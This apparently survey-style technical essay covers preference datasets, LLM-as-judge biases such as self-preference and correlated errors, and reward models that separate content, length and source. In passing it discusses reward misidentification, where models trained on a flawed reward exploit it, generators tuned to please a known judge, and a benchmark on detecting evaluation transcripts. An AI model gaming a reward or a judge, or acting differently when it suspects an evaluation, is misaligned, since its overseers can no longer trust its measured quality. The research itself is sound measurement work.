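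In the nearest-candidate model, the judge's standard varies from case to case with mean $m$ and spread $s$, and the researcher needs to vary the midpoint between the candidates. Win rates in this model depend on the midpoint and not on the gap, so changing the gap at the same midpoint adds no information. Comparisons at a single midpoint $M$ determine only the ratio $(M-m)/s$. If the lower candidate wins 69% of the time, the average standard could be 1 below the midpoint with a spread of 2, or 0.5 below it with a spread of 1. Comparisons at a second midpoint distinguish these two cases. Real judges probably have both kinds of randomness, so it's safest to vary both the gap and the midpoint.

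Close pairs are still useful for measuring source bias. If the judge adds a constant bonus $b$ for one source, the log-odds become $2kg(a-M) + b$. The first term approaches zero as the gap $g$ shrinks, so the log-odds for nearly identical candidates are approximately $b$. A dataset therefore needs widely spaced pairs to estimate the judge's standard and close pairs to estimate its bias.

### Similar candidates in practice

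Widely spaced pairs don't arise by themselves, because language models tend to answer alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had 15,000 people from representative samples in five countries choose among answers to everyday chatbot prompts. They also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, then placed the people and the models on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

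People varied widely within every country. The models' English answers were nearly all secular-rational and oriented toward self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. But this analysis excludes the times participants chose a fourth option, a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They chose it 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States, which means many people were content with a model's default answer. When those choices are included, preferences shift toward self-expression, but a substantial share of people in each country still lean toward survival values.

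Builders of preference datasets usually sample candidates independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers this way, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. An annotator who wants such an answer can't choose one if the set has none. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help.

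Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt mentioned neither.

They then tested whether models could learn preferences from such data. Three datasets used the same prompts and the same judge, built on GPT-4o, which picked the answer that best expressed a given value. Only the candidates differed. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct beat its original version under that judge, after fine-tuning on the chosen answers and then on chosen and rejected pairs:

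| Value the judge rewarded | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Using 21 generators helped much less than asking one generator for different answers. These negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model. The exception was steering the small model toward survival values with examples in its prompt.

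The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so these win rates measure how well the models learned that judge's standard, and people might not prefer the trained models. This is the right measure for studying spacing, because the judge applied the same standard to all three datasets and independent sampling mostly failed to reveal it. The gains could be smaller with human annotators, who weigh many things at once.

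The *Community Alignment* dataset, which the same team built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidates, so a researcher can see how much their standards differ. In the first turn of each conversation, the model wrote three of the four candidates together so that they would differ, and the fourth is a default Llama answer. If the default wins often, annotators may prefer its values, or answers written separately may read better.

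Candidates made to be different are useful for estimating the judge's standard, but they are not what a generator would normally write. A researcher who wants to know where a generator's ordinary answers lie relative to that standard needs to collect ordinary answers as well.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

Widely spaced answers usually differ in several ways. A dataset builder can find out which feature a judge responds to by changing one and keeping the rest fixed. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o expand a correct answer into a short explanation and write a second version with one planted error. They also made polished versions of the pairs, and padded versions in which the flawed answer was about twice as long.

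Llama-3.3-70B picked the correct answer in both the plain and polished versions of 73.9% of 245 hard items, but in both the plain and padded versions of only 32.2%. If both figures cover the same items, padding made it stop picking the correct answer on at least 41.7% of them, because both figures require a correct pick in the plain version. One model wrote both answers in each pair, so this is a misplaced standard, in which length outweighs correctness, rather than source bias.

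Li and colleagues explain why both candidates should come from the same model. When different models wrote the candidates, style already influenced which one people chose. Rewriting the answers later mixes the new change with those existing differences and may reverse the preference the original label recorded.

To test for source bias, the builder could change only the features that identify an answer's source. For example, the builder could rewrite B's answer with A's usual opening and layout, keeping the content the same, and check whether the judge's choice changes. If it does, the judge is responding to those features, either because it prefers them or because it uses them to infer authorship.

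*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out a drawback of very small edits. If the error is the only difference between two texts, a judge can find it by comparing them, without assessing either as a whole. In the *RankJudge* benchmark, the generator writes the two conversations separately, from matched outlines, and the user creates an opportunity for the same mistake in both. This controls the pairs less tightly but resembles ordinary judging more. Minimal edits are better for measuring a judge's response to one feature, while separately written pairs are better for learning how much that feature matters in normal use.

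### Replacing the generator

A dataset whose candidates all come from one generator may reflect that generator's habits, so it's worth rebuilding part of the dataset with another. Tang and colleagues first used GPT-5.5 to write their conversations and ranked 21 judges by how well they found the planted flaws. GPT-5.5 came second and Claude Opus 4.7 eleventh. When Opus wrote the conversations, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979.

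Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but both conversations in each pair came from the same generator, so a bias towards its own text would not lead a judge to choose one over the other. Perhaps a model recognises a flaw more easily when its own interpretation of that flaw shaped the text. The second set had only 107 usable pairs, compared with 652 in the first, so the exact ranks are uncertain.

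GPT-4o had no such advantage in the benchmark of Li, Liu and colleagues, where it wrote the planted errors but ranked sixth of seven judges. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the errors instead, the judges' rankings stayed similar on four of the five conditions that could be compared, but their accuracy was up to 40 points lower, even though the errors had been matched for subtlety. Judge rankings may therefore carry over from one generator's data to another's even when accuracy scores don't.

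*EvalDetectBench* fully crossed six generators with six judges, which estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Every transcript here came from ordinary use, so the generator shouldn't have mattered, but it explained 11.25% of the variation in the estimates. All six judges gave Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the lowest estimates on average. A judge's average estimates for its own family's transcripts and for others' differed by only 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. In this crossed design, most of the effect is therefore attributable to the generators, and little to judges treating their own family differently.

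The effect persisted when another model rewrote up to the last nine messages of each conversation, so a builder may have to regenerate an entire long conversation to change its generator.

The study also proposes a correction that moves the scores of each group of transcripts a tenth of the way toward those the judge gives its own family. This makes sense when the true answer is the same for every generator. But in preference data, some generators really are better, and evening out their scores would remove that difference along with any bias.

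### Asking judges what they want

Absolute scores can show whether both candidates in a pair are good or both are poor. Asking a judge for its ideal answer before it sees the candidates gives a separate estimate of its standard, as New Jersey arbitration awards did when arbitrators set the award themselves instead of choosing one side's offer.

Scores and choices aren't interchangeable. When Tang and colleagues asked judges to rate each conversation from 1 to 10, the ranking of judges correlated at 0.809 with the ranking from pairwise choices. Dataset builders should use scores to supplement comparisons and check how far the two agree.

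A language model's account of its preferences may also be unreliable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about their own behaviour, 30 times each. The answers were consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. The questions were about how models respond to users, not how they judge, so the result may not apply to judging.

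A dataset builder can test whether an ideal answer is really the judge's standard by having an unrelated model rewrite it to hide its source, then entering it as a candidate. If it often loses, either it isn't the judge's standard or the rewriting changed something that mattered.

### Recording where candidates came from

None of these analyses is possible if the dataset keeps only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For each candidate, the record should also name:

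- the generator and its version
- any information about the judge in its instructions
- the judges or reward models that its developers trained it against
- the number of answers from which someone selected it, and the judge or reward model that made the selection
- any training text from the judge's own family of models.

The record also needs the judge's identity and the order in which it saw the candidates.

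The selection history is easy to overlook. Suppose a reward model trained on A's choices selected half of the supposedly blind candidates in the earlier example, and those candidates won 68% of the time. The blind win rate under A would appear to be 61.5% instead of 55%, and the measured effect of information would be 6.5 points instead of 13.

### How many comparisons are enough

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for detecting that a win rate differs from 50%. If $\delta$ is the difference, a study needs about

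$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgments, not counting ties, for a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A true win rate of 56% requires about 731 judgments, and one of 55% requires about 1,050. Among pairs of models with at least 200 such judgments on Arena, 17.6% had win rates within ten points of even. An inconclusive result for such a pair may only mean that the study was too small.

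Splitting a win rate into parts takes more data. By the same calculation, detecting the 12-point positioning effect in the earlier example requires about 700 comparisons in each of the four cells, or 2,800 in total, because the estimate combines the random error of four win rates. Detecting the two-point difference between the judges would take about 13,000 comparisons per judge. Fewer may be enough if both judges assess the same candidates, because a candidate that does well under one judge will often do well under the other. But most studies large enough to detect the positioning effect will be far too small to detect the difference between the judges.

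Curated prompts can make differences easier to detect by reducing the variation between prompts. Lee found that this variation was lower by a factor of 1.5 with MT-Bench, a standard set of curated test questions, than with Arena. However, the results apply to a narrower range of uses.

Adding prompts can't compensate for having few judges. In the model from *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the error from generator-by-judge interactions shrinks only as the number of judges grows. If these interactions have a standard deviation of two points, a study with two judges can't reliably detect differences between generators smaller than about 3.9 points, however many prompts it uses. This limit applies to conclusions about judges in general, but not to conclusions about only the two judges in the study.

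Repeating judgments also helps. With only one judgment per combination of generator, prompt and judge, we can't tell a judge's particular reaction to an answer from random noise, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three.

### When the second judge shares the first one's taste

The 15-point example uses judge B as a control, on the assumption that B doesn't share A's particular tastes. Language-model judges often make the same mistakes, which makes this assumption doubtful. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain roughly as much information as

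$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated $\rho$ at 0.391 for nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Hard items and wrong answer keys could account for some of this. But in about half of these shared errors the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items, so the judges also seem to have a common lean.

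Judges from different companies can still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that mixing families under a common prompt didn't make errors independent. Several votes on the same pair also shouldn't be counted as separate pairs. In samples of 100 pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a significant difference 79% of the time when it treated every vote as independent and 52% of the time when it counted each pair once.

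These studies measured errors on questions with known answers, and judges that make the same errors needn't have the same stylistic preferences. Contreras offers some evidence that judges do share such preferences. When a panel of three judges from different companies rated how verbose models were, its ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. On a broad measure of helpfulness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Contreras considers the helpfulness result suggestive but not established.

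The 15-point split would be distorted if A and B shared a taste. Suppose the description of A leads the generator to write more confidently, and B also rewards confidence. Informed candidates might then win 60% of the time under B instead of 54%. The same calculation would then attribute seven points to general improvement and six to positioning, even though the answers were no better than before.

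The safer control is therefore a group of people, or a test of correctness where one exists. People need only judge a random sample of the blind and informed candidates that A and B judged, but the sample would need about 1,500 comparisons in each condition to distinguish a one-point improvement from a seven-point one.

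## Reward models with separate terms for content, source and judge

An ordinary reward model learns a single score from the text alone, even when the dataset records who wrote each candidate and who judged it. If generator A keeps winning because its answers are well positioned, the model may learn to give higher scores to the features that make A's text recognisable, as well as to those that made it good.

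### Credit for a recognisable style

Suppose A's answers are always one unit more accurate than B's and always open with a summary, while B's never do. The judge cares only about accuracy and picks A 70% of the time. A reward model with one weight for accuracy and one for summaries fits these choices perfectly whenever the two weights add up to 0.85. If both weights start at zero, training raises them at the same rate, because the two features always appear together, and each ends at 0.425. The reward model then predicts that an answer with a summary will beat an equally accurate answer without one 60% of the time, though summaries don't affect this judge's choices.

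The split is worse if summaries are easier for the reward model to detect than accuracy. If a summary changes the model's internal representation of an answer twice as much as the extra accuracy does, the summary gets 0.68 of the 0.85.

Testing on held-out comparisons from the same generators won't reveal the mistake, because summaries and accuracy are correlated there too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) calls this *reward misidentification*, where a learned reward predicts held-out choices well but leads to poor behaviour once a model is trained to maximise it. Training breaks the correlation because the generator can now produce summaries without accuracy.

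A language model that learns to judge from another model's verdicts can also come to favor that model's answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on verdicts by GPT-4. The resulting judge picked GPT-4's answers over other models' about 75% of the time, while people picked them 62.8% of the time. These figures count ties against GPT-4, so part of the gap may exist because people declare more ties. But the bias also appeared on a test in which GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer. The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts was right 18.2% of the time on this test, compared with 26.9% for one trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's, even though the GPT-4-trained judge was more accurate on ordinary tests.

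### Adding terms for source and judge

The extended Bradley-Terry model gives the source its own term, so that the content score doesn't have to explain every win. Let $c(x,y)$ be the content score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $g(y)$ the generator that wrote it. For judge $j$, with $y$ shown first,

$$\ln\frac{P_j(y \succ y')}{P_j(y' \succ y)} = c(x,y) - c(x,y') + \lambda_{j,g(y)} - \lambda_{j,g(y')} + \kappa_j.$$

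The term $\lambda_{j,g}$ is judge $j$'s leaning toward generator $g$, and $\kappa_j$ is the judge's order bias. The developer trains generators on the content score $c$ alone. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.85. If the judge's leaning accounts for 0.40 of that, the content scores differ by 0.45, which predicts a 61% win rate under a judge with no leaning.

A reward model needs a separate value for each judge's leaning toward a source. Chae and colleagues found that self-preference varied widely between the judges they tested, although the average was not significant. A term shared by all judges would therefore have hidden most of the self-preference.

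*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses a simpler model, which gives each judge one number for how consistently its choices follow a ranking common to all judges. This reduces the influence of erratic judges, but it can't represent favouritism, because a judge's number multiplies every difference in score equally, whoever wrote the answers.

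Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a model with source terms to MT-Bench. They estimate that GPT-4 favours models from its own provider by 0.411 in log-odds, enough to turn an even match into 60:40, but they give no confidence interval. Their correction also raised the scores of models from the judge's provider, although removing favouritism should lower them. They attribute the shifts to the design of the tournament, in which some models appeared in second position far more often than others. The corrections therefore seem to mix several effects, and the 0.411 is weak evidence of source bias.

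### When the terms can be estimated

With a single judge, source terms have the same ambiguity as a win rate, because adding 0.411 to the quality of every OpenAI model and setting GPT-4's leaning to zero leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for any fixed feature of an answer. Let $q_i$ be the quality of answer $i$, let $x_i$ be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, and let $\gamma$ be the judge's bonus for elaboration. For any number $\delta$,

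$$q_i + \gamma x_i = (q_i + \delta x_i) + (\gamma - \delta)\,x_i,$$

so quality can absorb any part of the bonus without changing a single predicted choice. On 48 sets of real judgments, every value of $\gamma$ fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Order bias escapes the problem because the same two answers can appear in both orders.

The same argument applies to sources, with "written by A" in place of "elaborate". If A always writes in one recognisable style, a flexible content score can detect A's text and absorb any preference for it. If nobody else writes in that style, a term for the style and a term for A apply to the same answers, so the data determine only their sum.

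When both candidates in a pair come from generator A, the judge's leaning toward A cancels. Such pairs therefore show which of A's answers have better content, but they show how A's answers compare with B's only if the two generators' answers overlap in the features that the content score uses.

| What the data contain | What they allow us to estimate |
|---|---|
| One judge, and a different style for each source | only the total of content, style and source |
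| Several judges on the same candidates | differences between judges' leanings, but not a leaning they share |
| Pairs from a single generator | differences in content within that generator's answers |
| The same content in two styles | the judge's response to style |
| Different sources writing in the same style | a response to the source apart from style |
| Trusted quality ratings for some answers | content apart from everything else |

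Suppose A beats B 70% of the time under one judge and 60% under another. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41, so the judges' leanings differ by 0.44. Software for fitting such models often constrains leanings to average zero across judges, which gives a content difference of 0.63, the mean of the two log-odds. If both judges share a leaning of 0.41 toward A, the content difference is 0.63 minus 0.41, or 0.22.

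Xu and colleagues made $\gamma$ estimable by having judges compare a terse and an elaborate version of the same content. Both versions have the same quality, so quality can no longer absorb the bonus. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from causal theory. It argues that changes to a reward model's architecture have inherent limits, and recommends collecting data in which the researcher controls how the relevant factors vary, as in the crossed designs described earlier.

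### Separate heads for content, length and generator

A reward model can produce several scores from one reading of an answer, each from its own small output layer, or *head*. *ODIN* (2024) used two. The quality head $r_Q$ and the length head $r_L$ add up to the full score, which the model trains on human choices in the usual way. An extra loss pushes everything related to length into the length head:

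$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r_L, \ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of training examples. Another loss keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length head and trains generators on $r_Q$.

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the quality head scored the chosen answer higher in 82.4% of pairs where people had chosen the longer one, and in only 45.4% where they had chosen the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the baseline. So it still favoured longer answers within pairs, despite the near-zero correlation over all answers, unless the longer answers' advantages in content were easier to recognise.

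*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added a third head for the generator. In its dataset, people chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. Seven generators wrote the descriptions, and the two in each pair always came from different generators. A simple classifier could identify the generator from the text 99.5% of the time. The generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%.

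A regression using only the descriptions' lengths and generators scored 65.8 at predicting people's choices, compared with about 50 for guessing. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model given the descriptions scored 66.5, and one also given video frames and sound scored 66.8. When people had chosen the description from the generator with the lower win rate, trained judges still chose the other description 63–80% of the time.

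The three heads add up to $r = r_C + r_L + r_G$, for content, length and generator. With $\pi$ as the generator's win rate in the training data, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big) + \big[\,|\rho(r_C,\ell)| - \rho(r_L,\ell)\,\big] + \big[\,|\rho(r_C,\pi)| - \rho(r_G,\pi)\,\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$ again keeps the heads' weights orthogonal. Without the added losses, the text-only reward model scored 61.3. With them, its content head scored 50.5, no better than guessing.

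One reading is that people's choices contained little that a model of this size could learn beyond which generator wrote the text and how long it was. Only one person judged each pair, so the choices were probably also noisy. But the loss makes the content head ignore everything that correlates with $\pi$, which is a win rate. If one generator describes emotions more accurately, its win rate reflects that, so the loss also removes this real difference in quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may discard real quality, and they use it to diagnose the dataset rather than to repair a reward model. The loss overcorrected in the audio-visual version, whose content head leaned toward generators with low win rates and scored 46.2.

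### Adjusting published win rates for length and style

Leaderboards use a simpler correction, adding the difference in length, and sometimes in formatting, to the regression that produces the scores. They then report what the regression predicts for answers that don't differ in these respects. Katoch and colleagues estimate that each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.163 to an answer's log-odds of winning under MT-Bench's judging. If A wins 70% of comparisons with answers two standard deviations longer than B's, its adjusted win rate is about 63%.

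The effect of length can be estimated here because each generator has a single score but its answers vary in length. The estimate assumes that a generator's longer answers aren't also its better ones. If they contain more of what readers need, adjusting for length removes part of that benefit.

Adjusting for length also doesn't remove the rest of a generator's style. Yang and colleagues looked separately at 310 pairs of similar length in the emotion dataset. The regression that used only length and generator scored 64.4 on these pairs, almost the same as on the full set.

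### Calibrating against human votes

A developer can check which generators a reward model overrates instead of listing the features it overrates. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models' scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena. Some generators, all trained on preference data, scored much higher than their Arena ratings justified. One of them was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model.

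CHARM takes answers from an overrated generator $O$ and a reference generator $R$ to the same $N$ prompts. The Arena ratings imply that $O$ should win a share $P$ of comparisons, and CHARM looks for an offset $\Delta$ that makes the reward model agree:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\big(s_i^O + \Delta - s_i^R\big) \approx P.$$

The offset acts as a source term with its sign reversed. Zhu and colleagues relabelled 20,000 pairs with the adjusted scores and trained the reward model further on them. On the chat questions of RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between good and bad answers, the reward model Skywork improved from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after further training on unadjusted labels. Another reward model, which had overrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO only slightly, got a little worse on average after calibration.

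Zhu and colleagues call the problem *model preference bias*, but it may not be source bias. Training on preference data moves a generator toward what judges similar to the reward model favor. The reward model may therefore overrate these answers because they are close to its own standard, which differs from that of Arena's voters.

The finished reward model has to learn the correction through features of the text, such as emojis. Before calibration, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. Afterwards the ratio was 0.61, so the new labels penalize emojis, although nothing in the Arena ratings shows that voters dislike them. The ratio fell because the offset lowered the score of every answer that Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO wrote.

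CHARM also inherits any inflation in the ratings it uses. If selection among variants has raised a generator's Arena rating by 35 points, the ratings imply a 55% win rate in an otherwise even match, and CHARM will adjust the reward model to match that rate. Ratings based on blind candidates would avoid this, but developers who submit models to Arena can usually anticipate what its voters will prefer.

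### Pairs that differ in one feature

Counterfactual pairs test a reward model's response to one feature directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions carried traces of rewriting. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgments per pair. The reward models disagreed with the majority human judgment in 39.4% of cases.

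To reduce this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the training data in which neither answer showed the feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice as the label. After further training on these pairs, average disagreement fell to 32.5%, with almost no change in general accuracy. The average hides large differences:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
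|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The reward models' preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for sycophancy was weaker than people's. But the answer with the feature loses in every added pair, so training on these pairs makes a reward model penalise the feature whether or not it was already overrated.

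*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training pairs that differ only in features that shouldn't matter and labels them as ties. A tie label pushes the two scores together whichever is higher, so the model learns to ignore the feature rather than penalize it. Reward models trained with these pairs were more robust than those trained only on pairs that differed in quality. If readers really prefer lists, though, a tie would be the wrong label for pairs that differ only in whether they use one.

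### Causal reward models

Causal methods are designed to make a reward model respond only to features that affect an answer's true quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the model's internal representation into features that should determine the score and features that shouldn't, such as length or style. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead constrains training so that scores are statistically independent of a factor such as length.

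The goal is for an answer's score to stay the same when only its length changes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* points out that independence between score and length is necessary for this but not sufficient. Suppose a reward model adds a point for long answers to factual questions and subtracts one for short answers, and does the reverse for creative requests. If both kinds of request are equally common and get equally many long and short answers, scores are independent of length overall, but changing any answer from long to short or from short to long would still change its score.

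Both methods also need someone to decide which features are irrelevant. Their causal diagrams exclude length and style from true quality, an assumption that the comparison data can't confirm.

### Reward models with an ideal point

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, represent a judge's standard directly. As in the pay disputes, each judge has an ideal point and tends to pick the candidate nearer to it. Here the points lie in a space that the model learns from the choices. If $f$ maps texts into that space and $a_j$ is judge $j$'s ideal point, then

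$$P_j(y \succ y' \mid x) = h\Big(\lVert f(x,y') - f(a_j)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(x,y) - f(a_j)\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. Each judge's ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all judges share. A new judge therefore needs only a handful of comparisons to set the weights, while $f$ and the prototypes stay fixed. Chen, Rege and colleagues report accuracy on par with much larger reward models.

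PAL has no source term. If a judge favours A regardless of content, the fitted ideal point will move toward A's answers, and bias will look like good positioning. Adding $\lambda_{j,g(y)} - \lambda_{j,g(y')}$ inside $h$ would let the model fit the bias separately, though the limits on estimating it still apply. PAL also infers positions from the same choices it explains. One remedy would be to learn $f$ and the ideal points from pairs written by a single generator, where source terms cancel, and then estimate the leanings from mixed pairs.

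Judges also need to be free to differ. Chen, Rege and colleagues found that datasets collected under rigid instructions obscure differences between people, so a model fitted to them may yield one ideal point when there are several.

### Why close pairs teach a reward model less

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't give every mistake the same weight. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of an update depends on how different the two answers look to the reward model. For the final layer, which turns an internal representation $h$ into a score, the size is exactly

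$$\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h^+ - h^-\rVert,$$

where $d$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The first factor measures how wrong the prediction was, and the second is the distance between the two representations.

If a reward model ranks two pairs the wrong way round, each by a score difference of 0.85, the first factor in the update is 0.70 for both. When the representations are 2 apart in one pair and 0.2 apart in the other, the updates are 1.4 and 0.14. The close pair's score difference then moves a hundredth as far as the other pair's, because applying the changed weights to a pair multiplies the update by the distance again.

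Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the average distance in the data to that pair's distance. On reasoning questions, where a single error can separate a correct solution from a wrong one, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.7% for one small reward model and from 71.7% to 76.9% for another. Results elsewhere were mixed, and in a run with different training data, accuracy on chat questions fell from 86.0% to 83.8%.

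This matters when generators have all anticipated the same judge, because their answers cluster and many pairs become close. Under ordinary training, the reward model then learns mostly from the remaining distant pairs, whose sources may also be easiest to recognise. NormBT would give the close pairs more weight. That helps if the small difference between two answers is a wrong step in a proof. If the answers are equally good, the judge's choice may reflect little besides source bias and noise, and NormBT would amplify both. Xie and colleagues didn't test pairs that were close because the generators had anticipated the judge. Until someone does, combining NormBT with a source term seems safer than using it alone.

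### When a correction removes real preferences

Any of these methods can remove something that judges value. A reader following a recipe may want numbered steps, and a reward model trained to ignore lists will serve that reader worse.

The usual statistical correction makes this error in a predictable way. Since comparisons can't separate quality from a bonus for elaboration, the fit needs a prior assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to elaboration. Xu and colleagues show that the estimated bonus is then

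$$\hat\gamma = \frac{\lambda_0 N\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,x)}{\lambda_0 N\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \tau^{-2}},$$

where $\phi$ is the apparent quality of the $N$ answers, and $\lambda_0$ and $\tau^{-2}$ set how strongly the prior pulls quality and the bonus toward zero. Take an unbiased judge and 30 answers, half of them elaborate, and suppose the elaborate ones really are better by 0.5 on average. With $\lambda_0 = 1$ and $\tau^{-2} = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.49. The correction labels almost the whole of a real advantage as bias and subtracts it.

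In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the correction helped when the correlation between quality and elaboration was low and did harm when it exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. With real judges, the correction increased recovery of the five best answers by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges that strongly favoured elaboration, but it did not help the strongest judges. On public benchmarks, it improved results on LLMBar, which contains attractive but wrong answers, and worsened them on two others.

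They suggest checking each judge and task against at least ten answers with trusted quality ratings, and applying the correction only if it improves agreement with those ratings. No harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 trials, although their sample can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%. The trusted ratings also show whether the people relying on the judge want the feature, which the comparisons alone can't show. If they do want it, the feature is part of the right standard and should stay in the content score.

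### Re-estimating after training

A source term describes the answers a generator wrote when the data were collected. Training generators against the corrected reward model shifts their answers toward what that model scores highly, so the old estimates no longer describe them.

The effect of a small remaining error can grow with repeated training. Suppose one answer in ten ends with a confident conclusion, and the content score still rates those answers 0.2 too high. Under the training objective described earlier, with $\beta = 5$, one round multiplies the odds of such an ending by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ and raises its share from 10% to 23%. Two more rounds, each starting from the latest generator, raise it to 45% and then 69%. If the ending was once typical of A, it no longer identifies A, and a term fitted to A's old answers can't correct for it.

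*ODIN* describes the direct remedy of collecting new human choices on the current generator's answers, retraining the reward model and continuing. This is expensive, and it works only if the judges are careful and their biases are under control. Scores from separately trained reward models aren't on a common scale, so a developer who wants to compare estimates across rounds should keep some old candidates in every round. Including answers from a generator never trained against the reward model would also show how much of a change is due to anticipation.

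### Tests on new generators, new judges and blind candidates

Accuracy on held-out pairs from familiar generators and judges is a poor test, because a reward model can pass it by recognising the source. A reward model that has separated content from source should also do well when that shortcut fails:

| Test | Result if the separation worked | Studies that have run something close |
|---|---|---|
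| Answers from generators absent from the training data | content scores predict choices about as well as for familiar generators | Zhu and colleagues, with two generators |
| New judges | only the judge's own terms need refitting | Chen, Rege and colleagues |
| Blind and informed candidates from one generator | the source term stays the same and only the content score changes | none of those above |
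| Generators trained against the new reward model | independent measures of quality rise with the content score | *ODIN*; Zhu and colleagues; Xie and colleagues |

After calibration, Zhu and colleagues' reward model agreed better with Arena on Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, two models they hadn't used to set the offset. But CHARM is designed to increase agreement with Arena, so this doesn't show that the reward model had separated quality from Arena voters' tastes. PAL's test on new judges shows that a shared space can fit their preferences, but PAL has no source term to test.

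The tests after training are more informative. Eight students preferred answers from generators trained with *ODIN*'s quality head to answers, matched for average length, from generators trained with an ordinary reward model. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on labels from each version of their reward model, its instruction-following accuracy rose from 72.1% to 74.5% with the calibrated version and to 72.3% with the original. Xie and colleagues had reward models select the best of up to 402 answers, and NormBT's selections scored higher under a larger reward model. That larger model was trained on the full dataset from which Xie and colleagues' training pairs came, so it could share NormBT's biases.

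A developer could run the missing test by collecting two sets of answers from one generator, one where it is told which judge will compare them and one where it isn't, and fitting the source term separately to each set. If the term is higher when the generator is told the judge, it includes the effect of positioning. If the term is stable, it could still reflect the judge's preference for the generator's usual style. Answers from an unrelated generator imitating that style would help to check this.
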